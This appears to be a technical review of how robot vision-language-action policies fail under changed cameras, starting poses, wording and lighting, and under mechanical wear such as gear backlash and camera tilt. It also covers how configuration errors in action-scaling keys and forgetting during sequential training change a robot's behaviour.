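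The researchers generated 500 variants of each of the seven kinds for each of LIBERO's four groups of tasks, 14,000 in all. They then discarded variants that all or most of their baseline models could solve, which left 10,030. Discarding the easy variants makes the suite better at distinguishing between models, but a model's overall score probably understates how well it handles randomly chosen changes of these kinds.

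The table gives success rates (in %) from the first round of tests for five of the ten models.

| Model | Standard | Camera | Starting pose | Wording | Light | Background | Noise | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 72.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
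| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 75.8 | 70.3 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 34.3 |

Moving the camera and changing the starting pose lowered scores the most. OpenVLA-OFT, a retrained version of an open-source VLA, fell from 97.1% to 59.7% with a moved camera and 37.2% with a changed starting pose. π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, fell from 94.2% to 15.8% and 6.6%, respectively. The standard score was a poor guide to these falls, since π0-FAST has the lowest standard score in the table but the highest score with a moved camera.

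Moving the camera 75 degrees around the table gives a very different view, though Fei and colleagues call the changes modest. A loose mounting in a warehouse would more likely tilt the camera by a few degrees, and only the mildest variants resemble that. Fei and colleagues also sort the variants into five levels of difficulty based on how many of four models solved each one, so the levels can't show how far a camera can move before success drops.

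### The wrist camera and the unused instruction

The camera tests moved only the camera that views the scene from outside. OpenVLA-OFT also receives images from a camera on the robot's wrist, which the tests left unchanged. When Fei and colleagues trained the model without the wrist view, its success rate after the outside camera was moved was 16.8%, compared with 59.7% for the model trained with both views. In a harsher test, they replaced the outside view with a black image and kept the wrist view. Three models still succeeded in 43.0% to 67.3% of episodes, but blacking out both views reduced success almost to zero.

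A wrist camera doesn't guarantee a high success rate, since π0 has one and still fell to 15.8%. When the arm started in a different pose, the version of OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera did slightly better than the version with one, possibly because changing the arm's pose also moves the camera.

A second camera can also hide a fault in the first. If someone knocks a warehouse's overhead camera out of position, the arm may still work fairly well using its wrist camera. When dust later covers the wrist lens, the arm's success rate may collapse, and the maintenance crew will probably blame only the dust.

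Rewording the instruction did less harm than most of the other changes, and Fei and colleagues tested whether this was because the models understood the new wording. When they gave OpenVLA-OFT no instruction, its success hardly changed in one group of tasks, which involved picking out an object. They then kept the scene the same but named a different target, changing "pick up the alphabet soup" to "pick up the tomato sauce". Success fell nearly to zero, and in most of the episodes they examined, the robot picked up the original object because it had learned which movement went with which scene.

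This holds more for some tasks than for others. With reworded instructions, OpenVLA-OFT kept a 99.0% success rate in the object tasks but only 53.2% in LIBERO's "Goal" tasks, which set several goals in the same scene. The loss from rewording shows that the instruction influenced the model's output in the Goal tasks.

*Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness on a real robot arm. The researchers trained π0.5, the successor to π0, to rotate a carrot and to move a banana back five centimetres. It did both almost perfectly but could not reliably rotate the banana. Warehouse staff could use such a policy for months without noticing this weakness, as long as each kind of bin always came with the same request.

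### When two changes come together

Fei and colleagues also tested OpenVLA-OFT with pairs of changes. They used six of the seven kinds of change, leaving out wording because the model made so little use of it. They ran 2,000 trials for each single change and each of the 15 pairs.

To measure how the changes combine, let s₀₀ be the success rate with neither change, s₁₀ and s₀₁ the rates with one change each, s₁₁ the rate with both, and S the sum of the four. Suppose each condition has the same number of trials, and someone pools all the successful episodes. The compositionality gap is the covariance, within that pool, between the presence of one change and the presence of the other:

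gap = s₁₁/S − [(s₁₀ + s₁₁)/S] × [(s₀₁ + s₁₁)/S]

The first term is the share of successes that happened under both changes. The brackets give the shares that happened under each change, with or without the other. Multiplying out and cancelling leaves

gap = (s₁₁s₀₀ − s₁₀s₀₁) / S²

The gap is therefore zero when s₁₁ = s₁₀s₀₁/s₀₀, meaning that the success rate with both changes equals the product of the two single-change rates divided by the baseline rate. In these trials, the model's success rate fell to 59% of the baseline when the camera was moved and to 40% when the starting pose was changed. With a gap of zero, both changes together would reduce it to 59% of 40%, or about 24%, of the baseline, which is a success rate of 23.1%. The observed rate was 19.05%.

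The gap was negative for all 15 pairs, so every pair of changes did more harm than the multiplication rule predicts. Twelve of the 15 gaps were statistically significant at the 5% level in a chi-squared test. Fei and colleagues conclude that robustness to combined changes cannot be inferred from robustness to each change alone.

Another way to predict a joint effect is to add the losses, as Shapley attribution does. The table compares multiplication and addition for four of the pairs, with 97.1% as the baseline.

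| Changes applied together | Observed success | Predicted if losses multiply | Predicted if losses add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera and starting pose | 19.1% | 23.1% | below zero |
| Starting pose and noise | 22.2% | 28.8% | 13.5% |
| Light and layout | 57.2% | 60.7% | 56.8% |
| Camera and background | 37.7% | 50.6% | 46.0% |

Under the addition rule, 8 of the 15 pairs did less harm than expected, though light and layout only barely. The most extreme pair is the camera and the starting pose. Alone, they lowered success by 39.8 and 58.0 points, so the rule predicts a combined loss of 97.8 points, which is more than the arm's original success rate of 97.1%. Addition makes sense if the two changes cause entirely different episodes to fail, and multiplication makes sense if each change causes a fixed share of episodes to fail regardless of the other. Anyone who reports an "interaction" has to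 say which rule they used, because the same four success rates can show more harm than expected under one rule and less under the other.

The choice of rule matters much less when losses are small. For the warehouse's update and worn pads, both rules predict a success rate of about 90%. The invented figure is 85%, well below that, so the update and the worn pads interact harmfully under either definition. The camera and background changes do too, because success with both changes is well below both predictions.

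Averaging over many tasks makes the gap harder to interpret. If some tasks are fragile under every change, both changes cause failures in the same episodes, which raises the gap and can hide an interaction. If the changes mostly cause failures in different tasks, the gap can be negative even though no single task shows an interaction.

### Higher scores, different weak points

Models have improved a great deal on this suite. On the final 10,030 variants, OpenVLA-OFT scored 69.6% in 2025 and π0 scored 53.6%. In October 2026, *E0.5* (X-Era AI Lab Team, 2026) reported success on 8,905 variants, or 88.78%. The model predicts both its next movements and how the three-dimensional scene will look after them. The team trained it on the standard LIBERO scenes and tested it on the changed ones with no further training.

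*ΔWAM* (2026) describes another model that learns to predict the future scene, with extra weight on the parts its actions affect. This model has quite different weaknesses. The table compares five models on the changes that have caused the most trouble. The X-Era team listed the figures for π0.5 and FastWAM.

| Model | Standard LIBERO | Camera | Starting pose | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 56.4% | 31.9% | 74.2% |
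| π0.5 | 96.9% | 78.4% | 73.6% | 84.5% |
| FastWAM | 97.6% | 16.0% | 46.3% | 66.5% |
| *ΔWAM* | 98.2% | 60.9% | 96.2% | 58.4% |
| *E0.5* | 98.9% | 84.4% | 83.7% | 85.6% |

All five models score within about two points of each other on the standard tasks, but they differ in what makes them fail. FastWAM fails most often when the camera moves, ΔWAM when the layout changes, and E0.5 when the arm starts in a different pose. A warehouse could therefore replace one of these models with another, see no difference in its acceptance test, and end up with robots that fail much more often when a camera is knocked out of position.

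The same model can also differ widely in robustness between runs. *ΔWAM* lists a rerun of π0 that scored 61.0% with a moved camera and 40.8% with a changed starting pose, while the original run scored 13.8% and 6.0% on the final suite. Differences in training or settings probably explain much of the gap, so the original scores may be weak evidence about π0's design.

Training data can make an even larger difference. Fei and colleagues retrained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 episodes with varied cameras, lighting, backgrounds, wording, noise and extra objects. Its success rate with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. With a changed starting pose, which the new data didn't vary, it rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. These results show that a model can learn to handle changes its developers anticipate. They are weaker evidence about unexpected changes, because the camera angles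 in the new data differed from the test angles by just five degrees.

The X-Era team report that FastWAM, trained only on tidy scenes, succeeded in 77.76% of tidy scenes and 1.92% of randomised ones on RoboTwin, a set of simulated two-armed tasks. *ΔWAM* lists a much higher success rate for FastWAM in randomised scenes, 91.78%, probably because that version's training included randomised scenes.

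LIBERO-PRO, a second extension of LIBERO from 2025, is harder. It changes the objects, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself or the surroundings. E0.5 averages 55.36% on it, but only 23.05% when positions change and 22.15% when the task changes. π0.5 scores 95.70% when the wording changes and 1.10% when the task changes, so the weakness Fei and colleagues found in how models use instructions remained in late 2026.

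E0.5's scores also depend heavily on which variants the experimenters chose. Both suites move objects, yet the model scores 85.6% on the layout changes in LIBERO-Plus and 23.05% on the position changes in LIBERO-PRO. Part of the reason may be that LIBERO-Plus also counts added clutter as a layout change, and most of the models Fei and colleagues tested performed better with clutter than with a displaced target.

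### Tests on real robots

Tests on physical robots are much smaller. The X-Era team tested E0.5 on three tasks with each of two robots, running each task ten times under familiar conditions and ten under changed ones. On a humanoid, successes fell from 30 out of 30 to 22 when the team changed the objects and arrangements, for example by using unfamiliar charger cables and twice as much litter to pick up. On a pair of robot arms, successes fell from 26 to 20. With so few trials, the size of each fall is very uncertain.

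For the master's thesis *Adaptation and Generalisation of a Vision-Language-Action Model on a New Embodiment* at the University of Tartu, Skrodelis (2026) adapted π0.5 to a physical industrial arm, a UR5e, for picking objects up from a table and putting them down elsewhere. Getting a working policy took 87 trained versions. Skrodelis then isolated individual changes by testing the policy under 17 changed conditions, including different cameras, objects, table heights and instructions.

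The robot completed an average of 80% of the task in familiar conditions and 40% across the changed conditions, where it never finished the whole task. These figures measure progress through the task, so they aren't comparable with LIBERO's success rates. Counting only completed tasks would give zero under all 17 conditions, even with a different gripper, which the policy handled comparatively well.

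In the thesis, Skrodelis moved both the wrist camera and the camera at the robot's shoulder. Moving the wrist camera hurt performance more, which LIBERO-Plus could not show. This fits the simulated results, in which OpenVLA-OFT kept working when the outside view changed because it still had the wrist view. A policy that relies on a wrist camera can tolerate changes to the outside view only while the wrist camera stays in place.

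The humanoid robot company Figure tested a more capable system in September 2026. Its robots tidied living rooms, made beds and folded towels in 30 rented homes around San Francisco that they had never entered before. They had practised the tasks only elsewhere (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). Using the company's Helix 2.5 policy, they completed 56% of trials, or 237 out of 420 according to 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026).

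According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, a trial succeeded only if the robot put away all 13 to 15 toys in the room, and it failed if a person intervened even once for safety. Figure also tested a version of the model without pretraining on its large dataset of human behaviour, using the same task data, training settings and reset conditions. That version succeeded in 9% of trials.

This is good evidence that the pretraining caused most of the success in unfamiliar homes. It doesn't show why the other 183 trials failed, because a new home changes the furniture, floor space, lighting and bedding at once, and Figure compared training methods rather than individual features of a home. The 56% is also less precise than it would be from 420 independent trials, because the 14 attempts in each home involve the same bed and narrow gaps. If outcomes within a home have a correlation of 0.1,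 the margin of error grows from about five percentage points to about seven.

### Learned simulators

Developers could run tests like these in a world model, without renting homes or building a detailed simulation of each site. A world model is a neural network that takes the robot's action and generates the camera images likely to follow. The policy responds to those images, the world model generates the next ones, and the episode continues without a physical robot. To trace the cause of a failure, an engineer could replay the failed episode with one thing changed.

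*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether policies fail in world models the same way they fail in a reference environment, which was either a conventional simulator or a real humanoid. It ran the same policies from the same starting scenes in seven world models and in the reference environment. In the RoboTwin simulator, it used 20 tasks and five policies, with 50 episodes for each combination. Two experts labelled every failure by type and by the stage of the task when it happened. A "planning" failure meant choosing the wrong target or order of steps, and an "execution" failure meant carrying out a good plan badly, for example by dropping the item.

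The world models' rates of these two types of failure differed from the reference rates by 15.9 to 33.5 percentage points on average. Rerunning the reference simulator gave a difference of 6.1 points. In one block-sorting task, a policy failed while grasping the small block in 66% of reference episodes and while placing it in 16%. In a world model called DreamDojo, the same policy failed while grasping in 6% of episodes and while placing in 46%, so an engineer relying on DreamDojo would have tried to fix the placing movement instead of the grasp.

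World models that matched the reference on success rates didn't necessarily match it on the reasons for failure. The world model that best reproduced the differences in success between policies had a correlation of 0.597 with the reference, but its correlation for where the policies failed was 0.052. Rerunning the reference gave correlations of 0.942 and 0.903 on the same two measures. Most of the world models didn't reproduce the success rates well, and one had a correlation of −0.307.

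The results for changed scenes are more worrying for predicting drift. Zhang, Tang and colleagues looked for pairs of nearby conditions with sharply different reference success rates, then remeasured them with new random seeds so that lucky runs wouldn't exaggerate the difference. Across 60 such pairs in RoboTwin, 95.2% of the world models' predictions understated the change. In one case, turning a bottle from −60 to −80 degrees reduced a policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Four of the seven world models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of only 20 points.

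### From the effect of a change to its share of failures

A one-factor test changes one thing and holds the rest fixed, so any difference in success beyond chance is an effect of that change. But the experimenter decides how large the change is and how often it appears, and these may not match what a robot encounters in use. For example, blurring an image in software may be a poor imitation of a scratched lens.

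A change that lowers success sharply in tests can matter less in use than a milder but more common one. In the first round of LIBERO-Plus tests, changing the starting pose lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate by 59.9 percentage points, and changing the background lowered it by 4.7. If a site has an unusual starting pose in 1% of episodes and an unfamiliar background in 40%, and the two never coincide, the poses lower the overall success rate by 0.6 points and the backgrounds by 1.9. An engineer who relied on the test results alone would work on the starting pose, even though the backgrounds reduce success more at this site.

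The suite's overall score has the same limitation, because it depends on how many variants of each kind the designers included. OpenVLA-OFT's 69.6% comes from a fairly even mix of the seven kinds. It scores 91% on the lighting and background variants and 44% on the camera and starting-pose variants. A warehouse would have to record how often its cameras move and its lighting changes to know which figure is closer to its situation.

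## Bench tests of ageing sensors and worn parts

Engineers can use bench tests to measure how quickly joints loosen. In a life test, they run a part for hours or weeks, often under a heavier load than it would carry in use, and stop at intervals to measure it. Most of these tests involve no policy, so engineers have to work out separately how the wear would affect a robot's success rate.

### Gears that loosen

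Many robot joints contain a strain-wave gear, also called a harmonic drive. An oval bearing turns inside a thin, toothed steel cup and presses the cup's teeth into a rigid outer ring. As these surfaces wear, the joint twists more under load. It can also develop backlash, or play between the teeth, so that when the motor reverses, it turns slightly before the arm moves. If the robot measures the joint's angle only at the motor, its readings can match the policy's commands even though the gripper is in the wrong place.

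*Accelerated Life Test and Performance Degradation Test of Harmonic Drive* (2025) reports tests of five harmonic drives, each rated for 50 newton-metres (Nm). The cup cracked in all five. Three drives ran at 100 Nm and failed after 6.0, 7.6 and 8.0 hours. A fourth, switched to 75 Nm after two hours, lasted 8.3 hours. The fifth ran for two hours at 100 Nm, two at 75 Nm and the rest at 50 Nm, and lasted 166.9 hours.

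All five gears lost stiffness and precision steadily from the start, but friction showed no trend, and efficiency hardly changed until the cup cracked. At the higher loads, vibration stayed fairly steady for most of each gear's life, and vibration at the frequency typical of a cracked cup became strong only in the last few minutes. A maintenance crew that tracked friction and vibration would have had very little warning.

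Gears can also wear badly under normal loads. Raviola, De Martin and Sorli (2022), in *A Preliminary Experimental Study on the Effects of Wear*, ran gears from two suppliers within the makers' limits and measured each one five times. Near zero load, one gear lost about 69% of its stiffness and the other about 96%. The first loosened mostly in the first half of the test and the second mostly in the second half, although both carried the same loads. Two robots of the same age can therefore be in very different condition. Raviola and colleagues don't give running hours, so their results don't show how fast the gears wore.

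The manufacturer Harmonic Drive (2021) states that lost motion in its gears, a measure of slack at low load, stays below one arcminute (a sixtieth of a degree) for life. The Raviola study doesn't name its two suppliers, so it doesn't refute this claim, but it suggests that buyers shouldn't assume the same of every strain-wave gear.

Other gear types start with some backlash and develop more. In a wheel-legged humanoid described in *X2-N* (2026), play in one joint grew from about 5 to about 50 arcminutes after extended use. At the end of a half-metre arm, 50 arcminutes is about 7 mm. *Design and Characterization of 3D Printed, Open-Source Actuators for Legged Locomotion* (2022) covers plastic gears, which probably wear faster than metal ones. Play grew roughly linearly, by about 45 arcminutes per actuator over 57 hours of simulated walking (about 420,000 strides). Efficiency fell by 3.5% in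 about the first ten hours and later returned almost to its original level, so an engineer measuring only efficiency might have thought the gears had recovered.

### A camera rotated by one degree

A robot that plans a grasp from a camera image has to convert a position in the image into a position the arm can reach. Hand-eye calibration makes this possible by measuring the camera's position and orientation relative to the robot. If the camera's mount later shifts, the software still uses the old values.

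If the warehouse camera tilts by 1 degree, the software misplaces a box 0.8 m away by 800 mm × tan 1°, or about 14 mm. *RoboCulture* (2025) derives the general rule that the error from a rotation grows in proportion to distance, while a sideways shift of the camera adds a constant error. A gripper that opens to 80 mm has 10 mm of clearance on each side of a 60 mm wide box, so an error of 14 mm brings one finger down on top of the box.

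Every health indicator could still be normal: the image is sharp, the software recognises the box with its usual confidence, the planner finds a path, and the joints reach their commanded angles. A developer's forum post, *Why Vision-Guided Robots Still Fail in Production Even When Detection Works*, describes this pattern in robots whose calibration drifts with heat, though it gives no measurements.

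A one-degree shift is large but realistic, at least for cameras that people handle. In *RoboCap*, Ali, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) examined 150 camera hats that people wear to record training data for robots. Heat and mechanical stress had rotated the cameras relative to one another by 0.2 to 1.1 degrees since they left the factory, with a median of about 0.5. At arm's length, this caused depth errors of 1 to 2 cm. A camera bolted to a robot's frame may move less.

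Even a new calibration has some error. In tests on several robot arms, *3D Hand-Eye Calibration for Collaborative Robot Arm* (2025) reports average errors of 1.29 mm in position and 0.39 degrees in rotation. At a distance of 0.8 m, the rotation error alone shifts the position by about 5 mm, which could take up half the clearance in the warehouse before anything has moved.

How much an error matters depends on the task and on whether the robot corrects itself as it moves. *Eye-in-Finger* (2025) describes tests in which a robot handled LEGO bricks with its calibration deliberately set wrong, 12 times for each size of error. Without visual feedback, the success rate dropped sharply once the error passed 0.8 mm. With feedback from a camera in the gripper's finger, the robot succeeded every time with errors of up to 2.0 mm.

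If a camera can see both the gripper and the target, the robot can steer by the gap between them. *Active Observation for Robust Visual Servoing in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) shows that the error from a rotated camera shrinks as this gap closes. With a 1-degree rotation, the error is about 1.7 mm when the gripper is 100 mm from the target and 0.2 mm at 10 mm. The full 14 mm therefore applies to robots that locate the target once and then move. A VLA takes in a new image every second or so, but it usually has no separate calibration to update. It learned the relation between image and movement from its demonstrations, so whether it corrects for a rotated camera depends on its training.

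### Pads, tendons, heat, dirt and gyroscopes

Gripper pads lose friction as the rubber hardens, thins and becomes smooth, so an item may slip under the usual grip force. *ROBOGATE* (2026) reports success rates for simulated grasping with a Franka arm of below 10% at a friction coefficient of 0.05 and above 70% at coefficients over 0.8. A coefficient of 0.05 is closer to that of ice than that of worn rubber, so the result is better evidence that lower friction reduces success than of how much worn pads are likely to reduce it.

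Soft parts can wear out long before the mechanism that moves them. *Physical AI* reports that the maker of one robot hand rates the mechanism for more than a million cycles without a load and the touch-sensitive skin for more than 100,000 cycles at 40 newtons. At 300 picks an hour, the skin would reach 100,000 cycles in about 330 hours.

Some robot hands close their fingers with cables called tendons. As a tendon stretches, the motor has to wind in more cable before the finger moves, so the usual command leaves the grip slightly open.

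As a robot's motors warm up during a shift, its grease thins and its metal expands, so the same command can produce a different motion at noon than in the morning. *Physical AI* notes that robot hands that estimate force from motor current need calibration for temperature as well as friction. Measuring instruments drift too. *Technical assessment of the NDI Polaris Vega optical tracking system* plots the drift in a tracking camera's position readings over the 2,000 seconds after a cold start. An engineer who checks a robot cold one week and warm the next may mistake the effects of temperature for wear.

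Dirt on a camera lens blurs the image and lowers its contrast, much like the simulated noise in LIBERO-Plus. A lidar, which measures distance by timing laser pulses, can miss distant objects through a dirty window or detect the dirt itself as a nearby object. Both sensors can keep sending data at the normal rate when dirty.

A gyroscope measures how fast a robot is turning, and its bias is the reading it gives when the robot is still. The bias wanders over time. Based on the noise figures that Ali and colleagues give for their gyroscopes, it typically changes by 0.00003 × √t radians per second after t seconds, or about 0.1 degrees per second after an hour. Left uncorrected, that would shift the robot's heading estimate by 6 degrees every minute. Robots usually correct for it by using cameras or by taking a new zero reading when they stop.

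### Learned policies on worn and low-cost arms

In *Taming VLAs under Robot Execution Errors*, Lee, Baek and colleagues (2026) added joint faults to the simulated LIBERO tasks to measure how much wear harms a learned policy. They combined friction, backlash, flexible joints and errors in gravity compensation into seven conditions. The table gives success rates (%) for two VLAs that had no training on the faults.

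| Simulated condition | π0.5 | π0 |
|---|---|---|
| No joint errors | 97.0 | 91.1 |
| Backlash growing with heat | 83.4 | 75.5 |
| Worn elbow joint | 55.6 | 43.9 |
| Friction growing with heat | 54.1 | 46.1 |
| Heavy payload | 44.1 | 42.3 |
| Three worn joints near the base | 43.9 | 34.5 |
| Worn gears in every joint | 33.2 | 26.8 |
| Worn gears and bearings in every joint | 29.5 | 23.0 |

Lee and colleagues also tested each fault alone on π0. Doubling the friction reduced success to 36.8%, multiplying backlash by 15 reduced it to 68.0%, and making the joints five times more flexible reduced it to 74.1%. If each fault cut success by the same proportion in combination as it did alone, friction and backlash together would give 27.5%, and all three faults would give 22.3%. The two worn-gear conditions came very close to these rates, at 26.8% and 23.0%. The comparison is approximate because those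 conditions also included a small gravity error. In LIBERO-Plus, every pair of changes did more harm than the same calculation would give, so mechanical faults may combine more predictably than visual ones.

The simulated wear was severe, with total play of about 1.5 degrees in the joints nearest the base and 2.2 degrees in those nearest the hand, compared with 0.8 degrees in the worn humanoid joint. Only the heavy-payload model was adjusted to match measurements from a real arm, so the other figures are weaker evidence of how much wear would lower a real arm's success rate.

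In a test on real hardware, a year of use made almost no difference to a robot arm's success rate. Lee and colleagues compared a new AgileX Piper arm with a year-old one on four tasks, running 25 episodes of each. The policy π0.5 succeeded in 43% of episodes on both arms, and π0 succeeded in 40% on the new arm and 38% on the old one. However, the team had retrained each policy with demonstrations from the arm it would run on, which may have compensated for the wear. A clearer test would be to train a policy on the new arm and run it on the old one.

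The remedy compares the motion the policy commanded with the motion the joints measured, and adjusts the policy as it runs. It raised π0.5's success to 76% on the new arm and 74% on the old one. Because the gain was as large on the new arm as on the old one, most of the imprecision it corrected was probably there from the start. The method can't correct errors that the robot's joint sensors don't detect, such as slack beyond the point where they measure.

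Training can also prepare a policy for faulty joints. *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* (2026) describes policies that account for the condition of each joint. On a Panda arm with degraded joints, their success rate was 10.8 to 12.3 percentage points higher than a standard policy's, though they did better in only 81.8% of the conditions tested.

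Low-cost arms are imprecise even when new. Yu and Qiu (2026), in *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, trained four policies on an inexpensive open-source arm with noticeable backlash and jitter, and ran each policy 20 times on each of four tasks. The policies' average success rates ranged from 32.5% to 56.25%. They moved a pen from left to right in 70% to 95% of episodes but sorted coloured blocks in only 0% to 10%. Yu and Qiu attribute most failures to unstable execution. Without the same tests on a precise arm, though, we can't tell how much the hardware lowered the success rates. The policies usually managed to move the pen, which suggests that the hardware wasn't the only problem.

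### Why slow wear is easy to miss

A sudden fault is easy to date because anyone comparing the joint's performance with the previous week's would notice the change. *BiPathCPG* (2026) reports one such fault, in which a gearbox ran under heavy load for 45 minutes before a gear stripped.

Slow wear causes too little change in a week to be noticeable. If the warehouse camera tilts by 1 degree over 26 weeks at a steady rate, the error at the box grows by about 0.5 mm a week, less than half the average position error of a fresh calibration. A weekly check that compares each result only with the previous week's, and triggers an alarm at a change of 2 mm, would never detect the tilt, even as the total error reached 14 mm.

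The success rate may not fall gradually either. With 10 mm of clearance and a perfect initial calibration, the gripper would clear the edges of the box for 18 weeks and start hitting them in week 19. If the vendor installed a software update that week, the warehouse would probably blame the update.

When the success rate does fall gradually, comparing one week with the next takes a lot of data. A fall from 95% to 83% over 13 weeks is slightly less than one point a week. If results within batches of 50 picks have a correlation of 0.1, detecting a one-point fall takes about 48,000 picks in each week, but an arm making 300 picks an hour for 40 hours a week makes only 12,000. With the same correlation, detecting the full 12-point fall by comparing the last week with the original period takes about 600 picks in each.

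Wear can also speed up, so its early rate may be misleading. *Performance-Degradation Analysis of the Planetary Roller Screw Mechanism under Multi-Factor Coupling Effects* reports that the error of a screw that turns rotation into straight-line motion rose from 7.0 to 9.1 micrometres in the first 50 minutes under load and to 17.65 in the next 50, although the threads had not failed.

Engineers usually check a robot for wear by repeating a fixed test and comparing the result with the robot's original condition. Qiao and Weiss describe such a test from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in *Industrial Robot Accuracy Degradation Monitoring and Quick Health Assessment*. The robot makes a series of programmed moves, and engineers measure how far its tool is from where it should be. According to NIST (2019), the test takes as little as 10 minutes. It can show that accuracy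 has fallen even if the robot still completes its task, but the total error alone doesn't identify the worn part. *Examining Workcell Kinematic Chains to Identify Sources of Positioning Degradation* describes a related method for finding which component in the robot's workspace is responsible.

### Duty cycles, maintenance and the policy's effect on wear

A life test keeps the load simple so that its results are repeatable, but differences in load can greatly change how long a part lasts. The strain-wave gears lasted 6 to 8 hours at twice their rated load, while the one that ran mostly at its rated load lasted more than 20 times as long. The *BiPathCPG* gearbox showed negligible wear after 12 hours at a peak load of 8 Nm but failed within an hour at 28 Nm. A warehouse arm alternates between lifting light items, lifting heavy items and waiting, so its life could fall almost anywhere between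 such results.

The policy affects the load on a joint. In the *BiPathCPG* failure test, the weight alone put about 11 Nm on the joint, and abrupt reversals of direction raised the peak to 28 Nm. A policy that often pauses and changes direction can therefore wear out a joint faster than a smoother one that moves the same boxes. *Soft yet Effective Robots via Holistic Co-Design* (2025) makes the same point about soft robots, whose bodies may withstand one controller and develop fatigue under another. Wear also affects what the policy does, since worn pads cause more missed grasps and the extra attempts wear the pads further. A bench test with a fixed motion leaves out both effects.

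Bench tests usually leave out maintenance too. In a warehouse, a technician may fit new pads in March, tighten the camera mount in April and replace a gearbox in June, so one robot's parts differ in age. If nobody records the work, engineers can't use the robot's total running hours to estimate how worn each part is.

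## Experiments in which the model or software changes

Software can turn the same network output into a different command, much as a worn joint turns the same command into a different motion. *Same Weights, Different Robot* (Tai, 2026) shows that one wrong entry in a configuration file is enough to cause this, even if the network's weights stay the same.

### How a scaling key changes the motion

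Under Tai's test, two robots run the same executable policy (the whole chain from camera image to motion) only if they would send their controllers the same physical actions in every situation.

One link in this chain converts the network's output into physical units, and it is easy to get wrong. Networks learn more easily when all the numbers they output have a similar range, so engineers rescale the recorded movements before training. For each dimension, such as vertical movement, they find a low value L, which only 1% of the recorded movements fall below, and a high value H, which only 1% exceed. They then map L to 0 and H to 1. When the robot runs, the software reverses this step:

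a = L + z(H − L)

Here z is the network's output and a is the physical movement. L and H differ from one dataset to another, so the software looks them up with a key, usually a dataset's name. Suppose someone enters the wrong key. Writing the equation with the wrong values (w) and subtracting the same equation with the correct values (c) gives the error in the movement:

Δ = (L_w − L_c) + z[(H_w − L_w) − (H_c − L_c)]

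The first term shifts every movement by the same amount, and the second stretches or shrinks movements in proportion to z.

For example, the correct values for the warehouse arm's vertical movement might be −10 and 30 mm per step, and the wrong ones −20 and 40 mm. If the network outputs 0.25, the correct values give −10 + 0.25 × 40 = 0, so the arm stays at the same height. The wrong values give −20 + 0.25 × 60 = −5, so the arm sinks by 5 mm. At ten steps a second, it descends at 5 cm a second when it should be hovering. If the network outputs 0.5, both sets of values give 10 mm and there is no error. A log of the network's outputs would look normal, but an engineer with both sets of values can calculate the error before the robot moves.

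### Replaying demonstrations with the wrong key

To test whether such errors matter, Tai took 30 recorded demonstrations from each of LIBERO's four groups of simulated tasks and rescaled their movements with the correct key. The simulator then replayed them from their original starting positions, converting the movements back with either the correct key or one that someone could plausibly copy by mistake from a related dataset. The table covers only demonstrations that succeeded with the correct key.

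| Tasks | Correct key | "Goal" key | "Spatial" key | "Long" key | Mixed-data key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 28 of 28 | – | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Spatial | 26 of 26 | 4 | – | 0 | 3 |
| Object | 28 of 28 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long | 23 of 23 | 0 | 0 | – | 1 |

Smaller errors also reduced the number of successes. It fell from 28 to 17 when Tai moved the Goal values a quarter of the way towards the Long values, and to 7 when Tai moved them halfway.

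Several controls rule out other explanations. All 28 Goal demonstrations still succeeded when the correct key was replaced with itself, so the replay procedure didn't cause the failures. The wrong keys left the gripper's commands unchanged, so they didn't make the gripper open when it should have closed. Turning off a filter that removed idle frames didn't change the Goal results with the wrong keys.

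The size of the error only roughly predicted how many demonstrations would fail. On the Goal tasks, fewer demonstrations succeeded with the mixed-data key than with the Spatial key, even though the mixed-data key changed the movements less on average. Comparing the two sets of values can therefore show that a key is wrong, but not how many episodes will fail.

The experiment's main limit is that it replayed a fixed list of movements with no policy in control, so the simulated arm couldn't react when it went off course. A policy with a camera might correct an overshoot, or it might end up in a situation its training never covered. The experiment shows that a wrong key alone can ruin a movement that would have worked, but it doesn't show how often a running robot would fail.

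Scaling values also complicate undoing an update to check whether it caused a failure. *Physical AI* notes that restoring old weights while keeping incompatible scaling values is not a complete rollback. If the warehouse did this, the arm could perform worse than with either version, and engineers might wrongly conclude that the update was harmless. Tai recommends recording the key, a fingerprint of the scaling values, and the controller's conventions (such as its control rate and which sign closes the gripper) along with the weights, and accident investigators need the same records.

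### Learning new tasks and losing old ones

Updates that change the weights can erase skills the robot already had. In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained π0.5 on five one-arm tasks in sequence, using physical PiPER-X arms, then did the same with five two-arm tasks. They scored each task from 0 to 100 by the share of its stages the robot completed, so the scores are not success rates. The table gives the one-arm results.

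| Task, in training order | Separate policy for each task | One policy after all five tasks | Same, with replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack bowls | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| Hang cup | 97.5 | 0 | 95 |
| Press button | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| Fold towel | 52 | 32 | 96 |
| Push box | 85 | 85 | 95 |
| Average | 86.9 | 31.4 | 97.2 |

Without replay, the policy learned each new task well, but its scores on the first four tasks fell by an average of 81 points between the end of training on each task and the end of the sequence. The two-arm results were similar. The average score was 38.3 after the sequence, compared with 88.0 for separate policies.

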